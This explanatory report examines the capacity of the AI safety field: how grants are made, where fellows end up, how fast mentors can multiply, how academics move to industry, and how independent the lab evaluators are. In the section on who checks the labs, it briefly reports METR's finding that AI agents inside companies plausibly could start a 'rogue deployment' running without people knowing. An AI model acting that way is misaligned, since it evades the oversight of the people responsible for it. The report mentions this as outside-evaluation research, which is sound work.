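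Other small programmes work quickly because one person can decide. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang started in 2023, gave about $10 million in 2025 with one staff member. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises its speed but notes that it concentrates on emergencies, such as an organisation about to run out of money, and doesn't usually provide continuing support. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026 and expects to give about $4 million. These programmes can find people a large foundation would miss, but they would have to grow enormously to handle billions of dollars.

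Longer grants could save more time at the big foundations. If a funder renews 100 grants every year and each renewal takes 50 hours, renewals take 5,000 hours a year. If each grant lasted three years, the funder would have about 33 renewals a year, which would take about 1,670 hours. The 3,330 hours saved are almost as much as two full-time grantmakers work in a year. Coefficient Giving has begun to make longer grants to some of its strongest grantees, and Redwood's new grant covers two years. With longer grants, a funder may be slower to notice when an organisation's work gets worse, but it could reduce this risk by keeping annual reviews for new or struggling grantees.

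Training could increase the number of people able to do the job full-time. 80,000 Hours found few courses for grantmakers. It names the Astra Fellowship, which has offered some projects linked to grantmaking, and a philanthropy programme at the charity Ambitious Impact. It also suggests that beginners practise by reading a fund's published grants and asking how they would have judged them. This costs almost nothing, but it can't teach someone to question a founder or refuse an applicant.

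A foundation can teach those skills by letting a beginner work beside an experienced grantmaker, but another foundation may then offer the trainee a better job. Each funder therefore has some reason to let the others do the training. Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation could avoid this by sharing the cost of trainees and agreeing in advance that any of them may hire the graduates.

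## What the competition does to the field's capacity

The field's capacity is the useful safety work that the available people, money and organisations can do. When one foundation trains a grantmaker and another hires that person away, the first loses the benefit of the training, but AI safety still has the grantmaker and the field's capacity may not change. Capacity falls if people move to jobs where they do less good, stop training others or leave safety work altogether. It rises if competition draws in people who would otherwise have done something else.

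| Event | People working in AI safety | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit researcher joins a lab's safety team | Same number | Rises or falls, depending on where the researcher is more useful |
| A safety researcher switches to making models more capable | One fewer | Falls |
| A lab teaches a physicist to do safety research | One more | Rises, once the training has paid off |
| A professor joins a lab's safety team and nobody takes over the doctoral students | Same at first, fewer later | May rise at first, then suffers as fewer students enter the field |
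| Two employers bid up one researcher's salary | Same number | Falls if the money would have paid for other work |

### Where fellows go

Fellowships bring in more new researchers than any single employer could. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek, yet many also leave some places empty. Even the best assessments predict performance only moderately well, so a programme with thousands of applicants probably turns away some very good people by chance. Zurek suggests that programmes tell applicants they narrowly reject about similar fellowships, or let them go straight to another programme's interviews. This would take few resources and could keep people in the field who might otherwise give up.

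MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, an acceptance rate of 5.5%. It used a language model to remove the clearly unsuitable applicants and help score the rest. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

Programmes can grow while their acceptance rates stay low. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship* guessed that rates had stayed roughly constant for two years because programmes had expanded as fast as interest in them. Pivotal, one of these programmes, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

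Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026, though some of them may attend two. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes that can lead directly to a job. About one in nine had gone on to another fellowship.

Clay estimated that 80% of former fellows were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs but outside the safety teams. Clay produced these estimates quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of an AI safety job. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field may be less likely to do.

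If the same shares applied to 2,250 fellows finishing this year, 1,800 would work in AI safety and about 100 would take other jobs at frontier labs. Some of those 100 might work on security or policy, but others would probably help build more capable models, so a fellowship can add people to capabilities work as well as to safety.

Clay's 80% is close to the figure MATS gives for its own alumni. According to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, 10% of those who finished before 2025 co-founded a safety organisation or company that is still active. More than 200 alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and similar places, but MATS doesn't break down this total by employer. An earlier survey, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that three people who had completed the programme before winter 2023–24 were working on AI capabilities.

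A newer MATS survey, from 2025, can't show how fellows divide between labs, nonprofits, governments and universities. In every cohort it covers, at least 80% of respondents are counted as working at an AI safety organisation and at least half as working at a frontier lab, so many people must be in both categories. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

MATS may also do better than most programmes at placing people. It is well known, so it can choose from strong applicants, and it has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, said in The Cognitive Revolution interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that about 15% of fellows already have a doctorate. Zurek expects short and remote programmes to keep fewer of their fellows in the field.

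How much a fellowship adds to the field's capacity depends partly on what it gives people. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills increase what someone can contribute. A stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job that another would have done equally well. But a trusted reference can also add a worker to the field if it persuades an employer to fill a post it would otherwise have left empty.

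MATS wrote in a September job notice, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact was "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst is meant to estimate what one more fellow or mentor is worth. MATS could start by comparing the lowest-ranked applicants it accepted with the highest-ranked it rejected. If 80% of the accepted group and 60% of the rejected group were working in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship would probably be the reason about a fifth of the narrowly accepted applicants were in the field. MATS would still have to ask employers whether they could have hired someone equally good instead.

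### How fast mentors can multiply

Suppose AI safety has 100 mentors who each supervise three juniors. If a tenth of the juniors become mentors each year and 15% of the mentors leave, the number of mentors grows by:

(3 × 10%) − 15% = 15% a year

If 30% of mentors leave each year, departures cancel out promotions and the number of mentors stops growing. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the field's real rates, but they show how much a moderate change in departures can matter over time.

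| Mentors who leave each year | Mentors now | After five years | After ten years | Juniors they can supervise after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100 | 201 | 405 | 1,214 |
| 30% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 40% | 100 | 59 | 35 | 105 |

People who leave a nonprofit can keep mentoring elsewhere. If 30% of mentors leave their jobs each year but half of them join labs and each supervise three juniors there, only 15% stop training people. In this example, the field still grows by 15% a year, but an increasing share of its mentors work at labs.

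Lab researchers can also train people who go on to work at nonprofits or government institutes. The mentors who supervise MATS fellows have included Nicholas Carlini, now at Anthropic, and Arthur Conmy, now at Google DeepMind.

Giving every mentor more juniors may not help. If mentors take on four juniors instead of three but have less time for each, the share of juniors who become mentors might fall from 10% to 7.5% a year. The field would then gain 30 new mentors a year for every existing 100, the same as before. Kidd said one person on Anthropic's alignment science team may have managed 18 people. A manager who spends 20 hours a week on supervision can give 18 people just over an hour each, or three people almost seven hours each.

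Kidd also said that the Anthropic team was tripling in size every year. Suppose a team like this has ten mentors and 30 juniors. To triple without changing the ratio, it needs 30 mentors by the end of the year. At the rates above, it promotes three juniors and loses one or two mentors, so it has to hire about 18 more from outside. If they come from ordinary machine-learning companies, AI safety gains about 18 senior people, although they may need time to learn the field. If they come from safety nonprofits, about 54 juniors lose their supervisors.

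This year's fellows will need supervision as well. If 1,800 of them got jobs in AI safety and each mentor took three, they would need 600 mentors, more than half the field's estimated 2025 workforce. Some will work independently or join teams whose managers have time to spare. But a rapid increase in fellowships could leave many graduates without a job, because employers avoid hiring juniors they can't supervise.

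### When AI academics moved to industry

Universities have already lost many of their AI researchers to companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked academic papers to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, the inflation-adjusted earnings needed to be in the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities.

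Researchers who permanently left academia published 65% fewer papers a year afterward. They produced over six times as many patents, although most still had none in a typical year. Their earnings rose by 63% compared with those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Departures increased mainly because more young people joined large, long-established companies.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. They compared researchers who had a paper accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company over the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

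This comparison is more convincing than comparing people who publish a lot with people who don't, because its two groups had similar records before the decision. It also shows why universities struggle to keep good researchers. When they help a young scientist publish an excellent paper, they also advertise that scientist to companies. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms leave the public with about 1,000 fewer AI papers and 2,000 fewer papers in other areas of computer science each year.

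There is less agreement about the quality of the papers that industry researchers do publish. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists' work became less novel and less influential after they left academia. The study covered 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research on scientific progress. But another review, *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), describes a 2024 study in which papers from industry teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited.

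Both findings could be true. Companies tend to hire young, highly cited scientists, so their teams may write better papers than the average university team even if each recruit does less original work than before. Some of that decline would probably have happened even if the recruits had stayed where they were, because companies often hire people just after an exceptional success, which few scientists can repeat every year.

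The loss of teachers may matter more in the long run. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was largest for doctoral students and for students who enrolled after the professor had left, according to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*. This supports the explanation that students missed knowledge the professor would have taught them.

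Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics who joined them keep a part-time university post. Some professors say such arrangements are as common as ever, while others say companies now pay millions of dollars for academics to commit full-time.

Industry may also have narrowed the range of subjects AI researchers study. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews several studies in which research by companies, alone or with universities, concentrated on a few tasks and methods. Safety research could narrow in the same way if most researchers work on the models and problems of three or four labs. That would make it harder to find a different approach if the popular ones fail.

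### How far the findings apply to AI safety

The effect on teaching is probably the most applicable to AI safety. A professor who supervises safety students is hard to replace, and when one leaves for a lab, future students lose out even if the professor does excellent work there. The start-up figures are weak evidence about safety, because the number of companies students start isn't a good measure of how many become capable safety researchers.

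The figures on publication are harder to apply. Akcigit and colleagues counted everyone who worked outside universities and similar schools as being in industry. A professor who left Berkeley for METR would count the same as one who left for Meta, even though METR publishes much of its work. Most of the people in these studies were not safety researchers, and the data end before the steep rise in lab pay of the past few years.

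Labs also have reasons to let their safety staff publish. Publishing lets other companies use a lab's safety methods and gives the lab a reputation for taking risks seriously. It also makes recruitment cheaper. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. A nonprofit that offers $400,000 and full freedom to publish may therefore be able to compete with a secretive company that pays $500,000, at least if neither job comes with shares.

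Publishing less may do little harm if a researcher helps a lab fix dangerous behaviour in a model that millions of people use. But if a lab's safety team spends six months on a method that fails and tells nobody, a nonprofit may waste another six months discovering the same thing. The field then learns less from the same number of researchers.

Companies could shrink the field's capacity more directly by hiring scientists mainly to keep them away from rivals. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in a working paper that large technology companies sometimes do this with leading AI researchers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* summarises and questions their argument, warning that economists are too quick to blame monopoly for practices they don't understand.

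A lab is more likely to move a safety researcher gradually towards work on its products than to pay them to do nothing. Someone hired to study deception might spend most of the year making a coding tool more reliable, which is useful to customers but may do little to prevent a catastrophe. This loss would not show up in a count of safety staff if the person kept the same job title.

### Who is left to check the labs

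Sanders and Schneier worry that the loss of academics will leave fewer people to criticise companies independently. The problem is worse in AI safety because outside evaluators need many of the same skills as the researchers who build and test models inside the labs.

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026 after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. METR has only about 35 staff, so if someone who knows one company's systems well leaves mid-study, few colleagues can take over.

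Government institutes can also lose people to the companies they test. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has said that such institutes struggle to keep staff. One director's move doesn't show how common this is, and people also go the other way. Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute after working at Google DeepMind. Institutes could make the problem easier to judge by publishing how many technical staff leave each year and how many of them join an AI company.

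An evaluator who moves to a lab may still do useful safety work and may help former colleagues get information they need, but is no longer independent. Outside scrutiny stays about the same if a nonprofit and a lab swap two equally good researchers, but if the lab hires both, the field keeps the researchers and loses an independent view of the evidence.

Competition can also affect evaluators who never leave. Someone who hopes to work at a lab next year may hesitate to write a damning report about it now. US law bars federal employees from taking part in decisions that affect the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with. After they leave, they may not represent the company before the government on specific cases they handled, although they can usually work for it. British civil servants may need permission to take some outside jobs, and the government can require them to wait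 before starting.

These laws don't cover the staff of a private nonprofit, which has to set its own rules. METR refuses donations from frontier labs and their employees, but salaries, future jobs and shares can also create conflicts. A former lab employee who joins an evaluator may still own a few million dollars of stock in the lab, and would gain if a favourable report raised the share price. The evaluator could ask the person to sell the shares or stay out of any work on that lab.

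Strict rules about where researchers can work next can make a staff shortage worse. Suppose an institute forbids its researchers, for a year after they leave, to join any company they have assessed. The rule persuades two researchers to stay, but three good candidates decide not to apply, to keep their options open. If the institute would have hired all three, it ends up with one fewer researcher. A narrower rule, under which researchers stop working on a company as soon as they begin talking to it about a job, would deter fewer applicants, but it would do less to reassure the public about reports they wrote before those talks began.

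### What the labs give back

Former lab employees have started several of the organisations that now study or criticise the labs. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI. METR began as that centre's evaluation team under Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. These founders know how the companies work and which questions to ask them.

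But a new organisation doesn't necessarily make the field larger. Suppose a former lab researcher starts a nonprofit that employs 30 people. If 25 of them come from other safety groups, AI safety has gained five workers and the other groups have 25 vacancies. The nonprofit may still be worth starting if it uses those people better. It adds far more to the field if most of its staff were software engineers or academics in other subjects.

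Labs also train newcomers. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, each working for four months on questions that Anthropic's researchers suggest. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 in total. At that rate, computing for 200 fellows would cost $12 million, far more than most nonprofits could afford.

Over 65% of the fellows in Anthropic's programme have published work from it, including methods and tools that outsiders can use. In one project, fellows developed and publicly released a way to trace some of the steps a language model takes to reach an answer. This suggests that a lab's training can benefit the whole field, although fellows choose from projects that fit Anthropic's priorities.

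More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. That is at least 70 people if the share applies to all 200. Anthropic says it has helped many others find safety jobs elsewhere, but doesn't give a number. The programme accepts people without a doctorate or machine learning experience, and past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. The field grows when fellows would otherwise have stayed in those subjects. A fellow who turned down a place at MATS to work with Anthropic may do better research as a result, but doesn't add to the number of safety researchers.

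OpenAI began a similar pilot for outside researchers in September 2026, with its staff as mentors, and it runs until February 2027. The programme could partly make up for the senior researchers that labs take from other employers, especially if many of its fellows later work at universities and nonprofits.

The labs' success has made some of their employees and early investors rich enough to fund work outside the labs, but it has also made researchers more expensive to hire. A nonprofit that has to spend a lab employee's $1 million donation on raises to keep its current staff can't do any more research than before.

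Donations can increase capacity more when they free experienced people to mentor others. Suppose a senior researcher spends 15 hours a week on budgets, recruitment and reports. A donor pays $200,000 for an operations manager from another industry to take over this work, and the researcher uses the time to supervise two more juniors. If both juniors would otherwise have left AI safety for lack of a mentor, the field gains three people, counting the manager, and no other safety organisation loses anyone.
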